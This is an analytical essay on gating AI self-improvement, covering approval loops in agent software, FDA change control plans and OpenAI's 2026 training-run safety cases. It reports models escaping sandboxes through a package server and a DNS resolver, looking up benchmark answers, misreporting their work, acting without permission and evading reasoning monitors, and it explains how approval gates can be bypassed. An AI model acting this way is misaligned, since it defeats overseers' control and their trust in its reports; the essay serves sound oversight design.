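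5. Once someone has granted approval, the software writes the change to a local branch, a separate copy of the code, and tests it there.
6. A person reviews the branch and releases it in the normal way.

Automatic merging has to be turned on separately from the loop, so an operator can first watch the proposals for a few cycles, as knuckles-team recommends. Cycles run hourly by default. Even with automatic merging on, the software never pushes code to the main branch.

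The approver in the fifth stage agrees only to the idea behind a proposal. The software prepares the branch after the approval, and for some proposals a language model writes the code at that point. Only the reviewer in the last stage sees the code, so that reviewer cannot assume a colleague has already checked it. The software can also mark a proposal as active in its internal records while the approval request is still pending.

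A component called the capability ratchet is an exception to the rule that changes are rejected when evidence is missing. It tests each branch and rejects it if any tracked capability has fallen below its recorded level. If the branch contains no capability tests, the ratchet does not block the change. Deleting the tests could therefore bypass the ratchet, although the other stages would remain. A passing run also raises the recorded level, so a lucky score could set a standard that later good changes fail to meet.

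Leaving self-modification off is a safe default, but a package that also leaves its protections off can still be unsafe. knuckles-team's *Epistemic Knowledge Graph* states that the same package's access controls on stored data are off by default, for compatibility with older versions. An operator who kept the default settings would have an agent that cannot merge its own changes but may be able to read records it shouldn't.

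### Proposals that cannot apply themselves

Director-AI checks a language model's answers against a customer's own data and can stop an answer as the model writes it, according to its package page, *Real-time LLM hallucination guardrail*. It can learn from feedback, but anulum's *Self-Improving Guard Loop* says the learning component only proposes changes. The component cannot train a model, submit a training job, change a threshold or promote anything. After a proposal is approved, the component passes on a description of the change, which a separate deployment program has to apply. Director-AI's learning component has no function for applying changes, while Agent-utilities has a setting that removes the human decision to merge.

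Each item of feedback must name the event and the person who reviewed it. Before the loop proposes a threshold change, it needs at least 32 items by default and a confidence interval no wider than 0.1. Before it proposes fine-tuning, it needs a better score on held-out data and the identifier of a version to restore.

These standards are modest. The default minimum improvement for fine-tuning is zero, so a tiny gain may be enough. In anulum's own example, the program proposes raising a threshold from 0.55 to 0.58, with a confidence interval from 0.51 to 0.61. The interval is narrow enough to qualify, but it contains both the old and new values, so it gives little reason to prefer the change. The calling program also supplies the scores, so this gate, like the one in Antahkarana, can apply its rule correctly to a wrong number.

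anulum's *Correction Loop*, which covers another part of Director-AI, rejects automatic corrections before the approval stage if they are irreversible or affect physical equipment. Refusing these outright seems sensible, since rollback would not help.

### A robot harness with an untested gate

*RegenHarness* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that directs a four-legged inspection robot. The software chooses the robot's next task, calls the right controller and determines whether the task is complete. Between missions, an updater can propose changes to the software's configuration, such as its task templates or failure-recovery methods, but it cannot retrain the models.

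Each proposal from the updater names the part to change, the mission records that prompted the change, the intended effect and the version to roll back to. It is then put through a fixed set of tests, which include ordinary tasks, outdated evidence, duplicate requests, interrupted runs and two skills competing for the same hardware. The new configuration replaces the old one only if it preserves the safety rules, passes the designated regression checks, improves a measure chosen in advance and is authorised for release. A mission in progress keeps the configuration it started with. The updater is not permitted to weaken these conditions.

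Requiring improvement on a chosen measure prevents a failure that regression tests miss. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* describes a simulated study with 123 rounds of skill discovery, in which the deployed changes kept passing their tests but the robot never succeeded at the target task.

The mission records need checking too, because the updater learns from them. On one circuit, the robot had to walk a loop back to its starting point. It began about 0.23 metres from the goal, and the software counted anything within 0.40 metres as an arrival, so a check on position alone would have recorded success before the robot moved. The software therefore also required evidence that the robot had left. In the recorded run, the robot went as far as 6.2 metres away before returning. If the shop's assistant could count a request as resolved before doing anything, its training data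 would also contain false successes.

Wang and colleagues demonstrated the robot's inspection and navigation, but not an improvement that passed through the gate. The survey lists the gain from revision as "not measured". The nearest evidence, from simulations of other robot systems, is mixed. In one system, an agent that kept every revision of a robot's software made it worse within a few rounds, while a rule that kept only revisions that beat the incumbent raised success on held-out tasks from 51 to 67 per cent. In another, a strict gate cut false promotions to 0.001 per run, but in the one series of versions that the researchers measured, the versions it chose succeeded 50 to 54 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for always taking the latest version.

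### How a switch weakens in use

A well-built switch can still lose its value because of how people use it. The designs suggest several ways this could happen but include no data on how often it does.

Someone may turn on a flag and forget it. Suppose an engineer enables automatic merging in agent-utilities for a two-week trial and reads every proposal. The documented setting has a default but no expiry date, so the flag could still be on a year later, even if the engineer has left and the company has replaced the model that writes the proposals. The advice from knuckles-team is to keep the flag off until the operator trusts the stream of proposals, but the engineer's trust would have been based on the old model's proposals.

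An authorisation that names a model version and an end date would avoid this. If the version changed or the date passed, the authorisation would lapse and the software would switch self-modification off again. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* similarly recommends that a system mark safety tests as out of date when it changes a component they depend on. That change could also cancel the permission to merge.

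Approvers can also fall into the habit of accepting changes without reading them carefully. With its default settings, the agent-utilities loop runs every hour and handles up to five topics each time, or up to 120 a day. If all 120 led to proposals and each needed five minutes of review, the reviews would take ten hours a day. An approver with only an afternoon free would start to skim, and the log would not show whether anyone had read the changes.

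Adding a second approver may not help if each relies on the other. It would be better to ask people less often, and only about decisions where their attention makes a difference. The survey suggests asking about irreversible physical contact, conflicting evidence about an outcome, and proposed changes to safety components. The shop could also adapt Soni's use of broken models by occasionally sending the approver a change that should be refused, such as one that removes the identity check. If the approver accepts it, the shop learns that the approval stage isn't working, without harming any customer.

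The most serious weakness is a credential that can both propose and approve changes. In anulum's example code, one short script creates a proposal, approves it and releases it, supplying the approval number as text. The code is only an illustration, but an automated system that copied it would produce a complete approval record with no person involved. In agent-utilities, a request to a web address grants approval. If the agent's account can make that request, the software does not enforce human approval.

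An agent may also find a credential that nobody meant to give it. The agent-utilities settings file can hold both the switches and a shared secret, so an agent with permission to read and edit the file could learn the secret and change the switches. According to knuckles-team's *Configuration Reference & Flag Audit*, the package reads some switches, its runtime toggles, from the running program's environment each time it needs them, so other code in the same program could change them without editing the file.

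The survey proposes giving the updater only the permissions it needs for the current experiment and leaving the authority to promote with a separately controlled service. Director-AI's external deployment program could be that service, provided it checks who granted the approval and does not just accept a number. In the shop, the training program's account could only submit candidates. The head of customer service would sign each approved candidate's fingerprint with a key that the assistant and the training program cannot reach, and the deployment service would refuse any file without a matching signature.

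## Medical devices that learn: approving the changes in advance

Developers of these software packages set their own standards of evidence, and an operator can often relax them by editing a settings file. Companies that sell medical devices in the United States have less freedom. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorise a device before it goes on sale, and a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission.

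Requiring a new submission for each change works for a pump whose design changes every few years. Machine-learning software improves by retraining on new data, and a company that retrained every month could need 12 submissions a year. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, warns of bottlenecks that would delay improvements for patients. The cheapest option for the company would be to freeze the model, even as scanners and patients changed.

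Congress created an alternative in December 2022. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, lets a company submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. The plan describes changes the company intends to make later. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission.

For medical devices that learn, the regulator gives permission before anyone builds the candidate, on condition that the candidate stays within stated bounds and passes a stated test. With most gates, someone builds and tests a candidate before asking for permission.

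The U.S. Code allows the FDA to approve a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the changes. This meets Massacci's condition for denying by default, because if an update fails, patients keep a device the FDA has already judged acceptable.

Another clause deals with slow drift. Many devices reach the market because their makers show they are equivalent to an earlier device, called the predicate. The law requires the predicate to be the version the FDA reviewed, not one changed under a plan. Otherwise, a series of small changes no regulator had examined could become the standard for the next device.

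### What the company settles beforehand

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The current edition (2025) keeps all three. Although the guidance is only advice, an authorised plan has legal force. If a company departs from its plan, its device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

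The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the device should reach after it. FDA recommends a short list of changes that are specific enough to test. A company might plan to retrain for better accuracy, accept images from new scanner models, or improve results for a patient group for which it had little data. The company also states how often it expects to update the device and whether every hospital will get the same version. All the changes must keep the device within its intended use.

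The modification protocol covers how the company will make and check each change:

| Part of the protocol | What the company commits to |
|---|---|
| Data management | Where new data will come from, how it will establish the right answer for each case, and how it will keep the test cases away from the developers |
| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change, by what method, and what triggers a new round |
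| Performance evaluation | The study design, the measures, the statistical tests and the pass marks |
| Update procedure | How the new version will reach users, what the company will tell them, and how it will monitor the result |

In the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and then of all of them together.

FDA recommends testing each new version against both the previous version and the original. Suppose a plan compared each update only with the previous version and allowed it to miss up to 2 percentage points more cases. Five updates could then raise the share of missed cases by 10 points without breaking the rule. Comparing each update with the original as well would prevent this.

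If an update misses a pass mark, the protocol should commit the company to recording the failure and leaving the change out. The company may, however, run the test again if it finds that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan. A rerun is fair if a technician loaded the wrong scans, but a company that looks for such causes only after a failure gives its updates extra chances to pass.

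The plan must also identify which changes software will install automatically and which need a person to act, review or decide. FDA is willing to consider both. It sets no separate acceptance criteria for automatic changes, but it regards them as more complex, suggests that companies limit how much such updates can change, and recommends discussing them with the agency before applying.

The company runs the tests and keeps the records. The FDA does not see each result before release, and when the company makes its next submission, the agency does not intend to re-examine changes that followed the plan. The arrangement therefore depends heavily on the company's internal quality controls. For devices that need full premarket approval, the FDA must refuse a plan if those controls do not meet its regulations. For devices cleared as equivalent to an earlier one, it can refuse for this reason only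 in some circumstances.

### An alarm that learns to predict

One hypothetical example in the guidance is intensive care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under the plan, the company may retrain the model to reduce false alarms as long as its sensitivity, the share of real episodes it catches, stays within a set margin of the original model's.

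FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original catches 90 per cent of episodes and the margin is 3 points. A retrained model gives significantly fewer false alarms and catches 89 per cent of episodes. The confidence interval for the change in the catch rate runs from −2.5 to +0.5 points. The whole interval is above −3, so the company can update the labelling, inform users and release the new version. If a smaller test had given an interval from −4 to +2, the same model would have failed.

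Later the company retrains the model again. Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate stay the same, but the model can now predict instability before it begins, and the company wants to add this to the device's stated uses. Early warning may well be an improvement, but it requires a new submission because the plan does not mention prediction, and the company and the FDA have not agreed how to test it. They would have to decide how early a warning must come to be useful and how many false warnings a ward can tolerate.

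A change can also fall outside the plan if the company tests it differently than planned. In another FDA example, a company retrains its ventilator software as planned but has to use a different method to establish the right answers, so it too would need a new submission.

### What happened to one real update

According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had a plan, or about 17 per cent, and 15 of those 28 were in radiology. The guidance came out in December of that year, so the share may have risen since.

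That count does not show how well the updates worked. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports the result of one update to Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease. At least one author is affiliated with Fibresolve's maker, IMVARIA. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and it falls back on version 1 if those details are missing.

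The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease, correctly identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without it, correctly ruled out | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The company had set a margin of 10 points in advance, so version 2 passed easily on both measures. It is less clear that version 2 is better, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that the gains were not statistically significant. The two versions disagreed on about ten patients, and the figures imply that version 2 was correct for about eight of them. If the versions were equally accurate, version 2 would do at least that well about 5.5 per cent of the time, so a gate that required a significant improvement at the 5 per cent level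 would narrowly have rejected the update.

A 10-point margin is generous for a device that finds 41 per cent of cases. If version 2 had found three fewer patients with the disease instead of three more, the interval would have run from about −9.1 to +1.2, and the update would still have counted as no worse. The plan also required sensitivity to be significantly above 30 per cent, which would probably have stopped the update, because 31 patients out of 83 is not quite enough. This is a good reason to have a fixed minimum as well as a margin.

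The 300 patients were also the test group in the study that supported version 1's authorisation. Reusing their data makes the comparison more precise and avoids the cost of a new clinical study. None of the patients were in the training data, but with each reuse the developers could learn more about what suits this group. FDA asks companies that reuse test data to explain how they will prevent this.

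### Devices without a narrow use

The FDA's method relies on a fixed intended use and a measurable outcome. Fibresolve has both. It answers one question about one disease, and surgical tissue helped establish the correct answer for about 95 per cent of the test patients.

A similar plan could work for the shop's assistant. The shop could allow weekly retraining on questions about returns and deliveries, require identity checks to stay as reliable as in the original version, and rule out new tools or higher refund limits. A version that began recommending medicines would need a new approval, even if all its scores had gone up.

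Generative AI is already making this method harder to apply in medicine. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use it. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency thinks open-ended inputs and variable outputs make it harder to confine such a device to its intended use. The device can also change through its prompts and guardrails, not only through the underlying model.

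That model may belong to another company, and National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* points out that this company may update it after the device is on sale. A manufacturer cannot promise to test every change first if it does not control when changes happen. To make that promise, it would need the supplier to keep a fixed version available.

Because nobody can test every possible input to a generative AI device, the FDA is considering an assessment modelled on the training of doctors. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages, first benchmark tests of knowledge, safety and communication, then evidence from real or realistic clinical conditions. The agency is also asking whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This could get useful devices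 to patients sooner, but monitoring detects a mistake only after the device has made it, possibly on a patient. The FDA's discussion paper sets no requirements, and the agency took comments on it until 19 October 2026.

A general model that helps to build its successor has neither a fixed use nor an agreed outcome to measure. Its developer wants it to find methods that nobody has thought of, so a list of specific planned changes would exclude much of what makes it valuable. A description broad enough to cover those methods, such as "better at research", would set no useful limit. Nothing comparable to a tissue sample can show whether the model proposed the right experiment, and the effects of bad advice may appear only in a later model.

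In the intensive-care example, the company had no planned test for prediction and simply noticed the new ability. This weakness matters more for general models, because one training run can add many abilities and the developer would have to look for the ones it did not plan.

The FDA's plan also gates only promotion, so the company can train as many experimental versions as it likes. This does little harm with a scan reader, because an unreleased version goes unused, but a developer can use an unreleased general model to do research.

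Parts of AI research are narrow enough for this kind of plan. If a developer uses a model only to grade transcripts, the use is fixed and human graders can supply the right answers. The developer could set the pass mark before training a new grader, compare each version with the original, and require a new approval before using the grader for anything else. For open-ended research, a developer would have to argue from many kinds of evidence that the next step is safe, which is the purpose of a safety case.

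## OpenAI: a safety case before a frontier training run continues

Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument combines test results with assumptions about the conditions in which the system will run, so a false assumption can make it fail even if every test result is correct.

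In 2026 OpenAI began to require safety cases for reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training in which a model attempts many tasks and its weights change to favour the behaviour that scored well. The model writes code and uses tools during training, so it can do damage long before anyone considers releasing it.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that refused fewer cyber requests than usual. OpenAI had also left out the classifiers that normally block such activity, to measure the models' full ability. The models escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw in a software package server, then broke into Hugging Face, which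 hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI responded by halting every job in its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then examined the jobs one at a time and let each resume once it met tighter security rules. It deactivated and encrypted the prototype.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the stops that followed in August. On 7 August the company concluded that its next model, Astra, might be capable of cyberattacks at the Critical level, the higher of two danger levels in its rules. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra until it met stricter security controls. Safety and alignment research moved to the secured systems first.

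OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while engineers strengthened the research environments and extended monitoring. It held back its largest planned run for longer because it first wanted smaller training runs and tests to show that the model behaved as intended and that the safeguards worked. This was close to a default-off training gate, although OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

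The events behind the next stop began on 20 September, when a model in training had to identify the author of a blog post from biographical clues, using an offline copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* gives OpenAI's account. The search tool returned nothing useful, so the model guessed which public benchmark the task came from, downloaded the benchmark's questions from the offline copy and looked for the answer there. It then found that the environment's DNS resolver, the server that looks up internet addresses, could reach the real internet, and used the resolver to pass messages to a public chatbot. After a test question about the capital of France worked, the model sent 18 more questions, including four about how to reach more of the web.

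OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring did detect such an attempt, raising an alert within 15 minutes, and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

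OpenAI abandoned that model, even though the reward signal had already penalised the behaviour. It then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own system again to look for other gaps. It added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the escape.

The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI first stopped only the one run and widened the pause later, so most of the work probably stopped for less than the full 11 days. The conditions for restarting were unusually concrete, because OpenAI had named a fault to repair and a test to perform.

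In late September OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the models in the pause. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained this promotion decision in a Wall Street Journal interview that the blogger thezvi quotes. Jain said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done, went ahead without asking for permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe.

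OpenAI never reopened the gate for that version. It planned more RL on the same base model, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to passages from the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. This seems related to the fault that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. It may have been much milder, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI held both models to the same standard without knowing the pass mark for honesty.

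### What the case for a training run must cover

OpenAI published its guidelines for these safety cases in late September, during the pause. They apply before a frontier RL run starts or continues. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they do not cover later use of the model inside or outside the company. The journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes three technical parts:

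| Part of the case | What could go wrong | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Training rewards cheating, or the model behaves well only when it recognises a test | Check the training tasks by machine and by hand, repair those that reward cheating, and set limits on test recognition that block the run |
| Containment | The model gets out of its sandbox | Secure the sandbox and the systems around it, attack them repeatedly to find gaps, and store transcripts so that nobody can alter them |
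| Monitoring | Staff miss misbehaviour or react too late | Detect nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour, and set a deadline for responding to priority alerts |

One rule under alignment training is that automated graders should not see the reasoning a model writes down as it works. OpenAI advises this to protect monitoring, because monitors read that reasoning. If a model lost points whenever it wrote that it planned to cheat, it could learn to cheat without writing down the plan.

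For containment, OpenAI recommends attacking every service the model can access during training, using partly trained versions of frontier models after a safety analysis. This advice fits the incidents, in which the way out was a package server in July and the DNS resolver in September. A team that tested only the sandbox itself could have missed both.

A list like this can cover only the failures that somebody has thought of. thezvi raises this worry, and doubts that following every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. OpenAI concedes part of the point, calling safety cases "an aspirational north star". The Indian Express quotes it as saying that they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because complex behaviour emerges at each new level of capability. The FDA has an easier job, since it can require a company to name its planned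 changes in advance and to make a new submission for any others.

### The dissent report and the vetoes

Once the training team has written its case, a member of another team writes a dissent report. The dissenter looks for flaws in the argument and assesses the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. This precaution is sensible because the people who know a run best usually want it to go ahead.

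The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Because each of them can veto the run, an unsafe run is less likely to be approved, but a safe one is more likely to be rejected.

The vetoes add more protection if the reviewers judge independently. Suppose each of three reviewers would miss a flaw one time in five. All three would miss it less than 1 per cent of the time if they judged independently, but could all miss it 20 per cent of the time if they relied on the same summary. The dissent report may help by giving reviewers something to read besides the training team's account. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that no single level of management holds all the veto power.

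OpenAI wants to hold research leaders accountable in their performance reviews for the safety case and the response to any incident. It also wants its internal oversight bodies to see each case and auditors to have enough access to verify it. In September, OpenAI was reportedly still putting these recommendations into practice and expected them to change.

### Stopping a run after approval

If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within the time limit, the affected run should pause automatically, even though it was approved. This fail-closed behaviour works well when an alert arrives while the person on call is asleep.

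However, the rule would not have stopped the September run, because a reviewer promptly acknowledged that alert and the run continued. Acknowledging an alert shows only that someone has seen it. By November OpenAI had a stronger rule. According to EconoTimes, if a model reaches the internet, the system now automatically pauses the work and alerts security staff.

The guidelines also call for a plan to pause every affected run when a new finding, such as a security hole, could invalidate the safety case. The September pause shows why the plan needs to cover more than one run. Only one model had got out through the faulty resolver, but the safety case for any other run that relied on the same assumption about the network would also have been unsupported. A company can carry out this plan quickly only if each safety case lists its assumptions and somebody can look up which runs share them.

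A misaligned model may have written training data for another model or graded that model's answers before its training was paused, and pausing does not remove those contributions. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI wants its training process to make every such use easy to find, so that staff can undo the effects. The shop has the same problem on a smaller scale when a bad assistant's transcripts stay in the training pool after a rollback.

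OpenAI's researchers should look for the cause of a serious incident by removing or rerunning parts of the process that led to it. The company should notify affected third parties as soon as possible and publish its findings once the investigation ends.

thezvi would add that a blocked attempt should count as an incident too. This would be a valuable change. If a model tries to escape and the sandbox holds, no harm follows, but the claim that training has produced an aligned model has just taken a serious blow. A record that contained only successful escapes would hide this, much as one refund rule hid the loss of another in the shop.

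### The three stages of November

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out a sequence of stages from training to public release. A model must pass a safety review to move between stages, and the review considers both the model and its safeguards.

| Stage | Where people use the model | Evidence before the model enters this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In sandboxes, with no live internet access during frontier training | A safety case for the RL run |
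| Internal deployment | In employees' practical work, with access to the internet and company systems | Tests of whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions |
| External deployment | In products for customers and the public | Further safety tests, alerts from internal use, and outside tests of the most capable models |

The safety argument has to change when a model moves from training to internal deployment. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it cannot yet be confident about the model's alignment. Once employees connect the model to the internet, the argument can no longer rely on the sandbox and has to depend more on alignment and other controls. A clean record in research is weak evidence that the model is safe to deploy internally, because the sandbox may have given it no opportunity to cause harm.

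None of the three stages specifically covers letting a model help build its successor. A model can already do useful research work in the first stage, such as testing the sandbox by attacking it, and employees can use the model more widely in the second.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central stopping system, which is the nearest thing to a research-use gate. The system connects every research job that runs a model, including training, evaluation and data processing. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that any job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification. The software running the model sends Control Room a permission request before returning an answer, and Control Room denies the request if staff have stopped the job.

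Output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. The delay exists because the software stores each permission for a short time instead of checking again for every output. If Control Room fails, frontier research models stop too, whereas the Kubernetes add-on by default lets changes through when its checker is down. OpenAI also looks for models running outside the system. As with Antahkarana's permits, though, the system can enforce the approval requirement without verifying that the approved argument is sound.

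### How far monitoring can support the argument

In a safety case, monitoring limits the harm if a model escapes and provides evidence that the model has behaved well so far. OpenAI tested its expanded monitors by replaying the record of the July incident. Business Today reports that, in the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before the models broke into Hugging Face.

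This is encouraging, but OpenAI had expanded the monitors in response to that incident, so the replay was not a held-out test. The September escape was a fairer test because the model used a different route, and an alert still arrived within 15 minutes.

The GPT-6.2 Astra results are less reassuring. thezvi quotes OpenAI's findings that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Recognising tests can make a model's alignment results look better than they should, and evading monitors can hide misbehaviour in use. If both trends continue, later safety cases will depend more on containment, which failed in July and again in September.

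The cost is considerable. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

### High and Critical self-improvement

Safety cases for RL runs exist alongside an older set of rules, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which ties safeguards to what a model can do. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three kinds of ability that OpenAI tracks: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High rating means the ability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical rating means it could open new ones.

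In the 2025 edition, a model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps every OpenAI researcher about as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, or if it has sped up progress to about five times the 2024 rate for several months.

Before OpenAI deploys a model rated High, it must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. For a model rated Critical, it must also have such safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model, so this rating restricts training as well as promotion. The safety case for RL applies to frontier runs whatever the model's rating, which adds protection during training for models below Critical.

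OpenAI reached the lower threshold in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra received a High rating and that GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, did not. OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model at this level that it had deployed externally, which leaves open whether an unreleased model had reached it earlier.

Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement is not happening today, and that nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely". This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed, without specifying what evidence would be enough.

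The framework also allows OpenAI to change its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. These conditions constrain OpenAI, but the standard for a candidate could still fall because of another company's actions. In August OpenAI said it would revise the framework to bring together the safeguards for training and deployment.

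### Who checks OpenAI's judgement

One objection is that OpenAI judges its own safety case. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject them. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The dissenter and the people with vetoes on a training run also work for OpenAI, which loses time and money whenever a run stops. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its pause hurt it competitively.

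OpenAI's main reply has been to bring in outsiders. On 16 November it signed agreements with four independent assessors, which thezvi describes:

- Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, has a team of six working within OpenAI for four months.
- METR, which evaluates what AI agents can do, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
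- Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems, will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developers' intentions:

1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
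2. Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The claim about detection matters most. If a model could plan subversion without leaving readable traces, finding no subversion in tests or internal use would show very little. I expect Apollo to have the most trouble confirming this claim because GPT-6.2 Astra has become better at evading monitors.

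Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

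The other assessments are narrower. METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is smaller. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models the public knows least about. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

### Access and culture

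In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's promise to embed evaluators with access similar to employees'. thezvi argues that the November agreements fall well short of this. They are brief pilots, the assessors cannot read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. None of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, so they could all miss a skipped dissent report or an ignored veto.

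Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in early October also see the agreements as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and recalls asking colleagues why the auditors had to do this after Altman's public commitment.

OpenAI replies that its protocols balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and describes the agreements as a first phase. It plans a longer assessment with Transluce in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company as saying that the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising concerns. A company has good reasons to protect model weights and security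 details, but they are weaker reasons for leaving compliance with the safety rules out of every assessment.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, thinks rules alone won't solve the problem. In an October essay in the Atlantic, summarised in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he argued that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, where redundant systems keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI responds that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

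Other former employees describe a similar culture. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people familiar with the matter, who say staff had warned leaders about weak security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. Their complaints were mostly about outsiders stealing information, so they are only indirect evidence about training runs. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working. One of the newspaper's sources says OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

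The September incident gives Robinson's argument some support. A month earlier, OpenAI had published a rule for alerts about a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. An escape to the live internet seems to qualify as such a breach, but the run continued for more than two hours while staff were unsure what to do.

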